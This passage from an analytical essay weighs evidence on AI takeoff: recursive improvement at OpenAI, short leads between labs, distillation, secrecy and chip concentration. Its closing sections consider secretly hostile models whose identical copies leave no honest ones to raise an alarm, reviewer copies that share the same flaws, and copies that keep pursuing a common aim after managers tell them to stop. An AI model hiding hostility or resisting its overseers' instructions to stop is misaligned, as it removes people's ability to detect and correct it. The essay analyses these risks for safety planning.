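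A self-reinforcing loop would produce such a bend, but so would a company recovering from a setback. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated ideas and computing power at once. The data partly support this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while later stages of training made the models far more capable. The sample of code is also small.

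Catching up is the simpler explanation for the start of the bend, but it explains the whole bend less well, because OpenAI's researchers credited its coding agent, Codex, with helping to find key pretraining ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra. People had supplied the ideas that the company sampled from the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. Ten months of data are not enough to tell whether the gains came mostly from a backlog or from a loop. If they came mostly from a backlog, the curve should flatten again once OpenAI has used it up, whereas a loop should keep it steep.

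Other measures also show less dramatic change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* dates an acceleration to the arrival of models trained to reason at length, but one of its four measures shows none. A change of method could cause a one-time acceleration like this without any feedback.

So far, the agents in these reports mostly help people build the next model. Good expected a similar partnership before the first ultraintelligent machine.

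### Short leads and copying

If one company were pulling away, its rivals should be falling further behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index in late October, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. Anthropic took the lead less than three weeks later with Claude Fable 5.2.

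The best "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the best closed models, which companies sell. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score. On 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. The gap depends on the skill. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found for Epoch AI that the best open model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

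These lags have not grown steadily. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. The gap widens whenever a new closed model comes out and narrows again with the next open one.

Followers stay close partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese developers increasingly distill American models, which could make American limits on chip sales less effective. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, though two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several.

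Distillation weakens an argument Yudkowsky made in 2008, that one AI's improvements would be of little use to another because their designs differed so much. A developer that trains its model on another model's answers doesn't need to know how that other model works inside. Ideas also spread through published research and staff who change jobs, and similar designs make those ideas easier to reuse. Several of the conditions for a global takeoff that Yudkowsky listed in 2013 therefore hold today.

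A short lag in months can become a large gap in ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed models in the length of task they can complete. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. If the doubling time fell to one month, open developers would have to match new closed models within about 24 days to keep the gap from growing.

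### What secrecy can hide

The lags also cover only models the public can use. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. OpenAI's chart includes an internal model that is better than anything it has released. If a company kept its best model private for three months, a follower that seemed three months behind would be six months behind, unless it had a private model too.

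A company in the middle of a software explosion would have a good reason to stop releasing models, because rivals can't distil a model they can't use. Its visible lead might then stay small until the end. This is the strongest case for a local explosion today, and public rankings can't refute it because they don't cover unreleased models.

But a company that keeps its models secret and sells nothing loses the revenue that pays for new chips. That revenue matters a great deal if Cunningham and colleagues are right that better algorithms alone are not yet enough to sustain acceleration. The company could keep selling last year's model and use the new one privately, but customers might leave for a rival that sold a better one. Holding back the new model is more expensive when rivals' models are better.

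Companies also have some reason to share. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss data gave competitors a clearer picture of its position, but thought common safety standards were more urgent. He proposed that each company adopt limits based on loss and other measures, and cross each limit only when it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Twelve days later, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned that loss leaves out everything a model learns in the later stage of reinforcement learning. Pachocki's plan suits a world with a few leading companies close together, but would do little to restrain a company that was far ahead or kept its measurements secret.

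Chips are harder to copy than models. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If rivals in both countries had the same model and used all the chips there to run it as a researcher, the American side could run about seven times as many copies. A follower with fewer chips could therefore steal or distill the leader's model and still be unable to run as many copies of it. When AI does most of the research, that difference could put whoever has more chips ahead, even if both sides start with equally good models.

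Overall, the public evidence favours a distributed takeoff, though one spread among a few companies rather than the whole economy. It could become local, without any new theory of intelligence, if the doubling time became much shorter than the time rivals need to copy, or if a leading company kept its best models for itself.

### Whether the copies count as one machine

If one company did win, its "machine" would probably be thousands or millions of copies of a model. The copies could work on different problems at the same time, and adding more of them would bring the same crowding and waiting for experiments as adding people. In the economists' models, they would count as a workforce, even though one company owned them all.

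For safety purposes, the copies are much more like one machine, because they share the same weights. Suppose there is a 1% chance that training makes an AI secretly hostile. If 200,000 AIs came from separate training runs with independent flaws, about 2,000 would be hostile and the rest could help catch them. If they were all copies of one model, there would be a 99% chance that none was hostile and a 1% chance that all of them were. The average number of hostile AIs is the same in both cases, but in the second there might be no honest ones to raise the alarm.

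Copies of the same model can behave differently if they have different instructions and memories. A company can have one copy check another's work, and this will catch ordinary slips. It is less likely to catch a fault that comes from the shared weights, since the reviewer has it too. Using a rival's model as the reviewer would help, at least if neither company had trained its model on the other's outputs.

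Yudkowsky chose the word "agency" to include well-coordinated groups, and applying it is a better test than counting machines. If the copies work together only because managers assign their tasks and combine the results, the company is the agency, and much of the danger comes from what its leaders want. If the copies would keep pursuing a common aim after the managers told them to stop, then however many computers they run on, they are a single agent in the sense that worried him.
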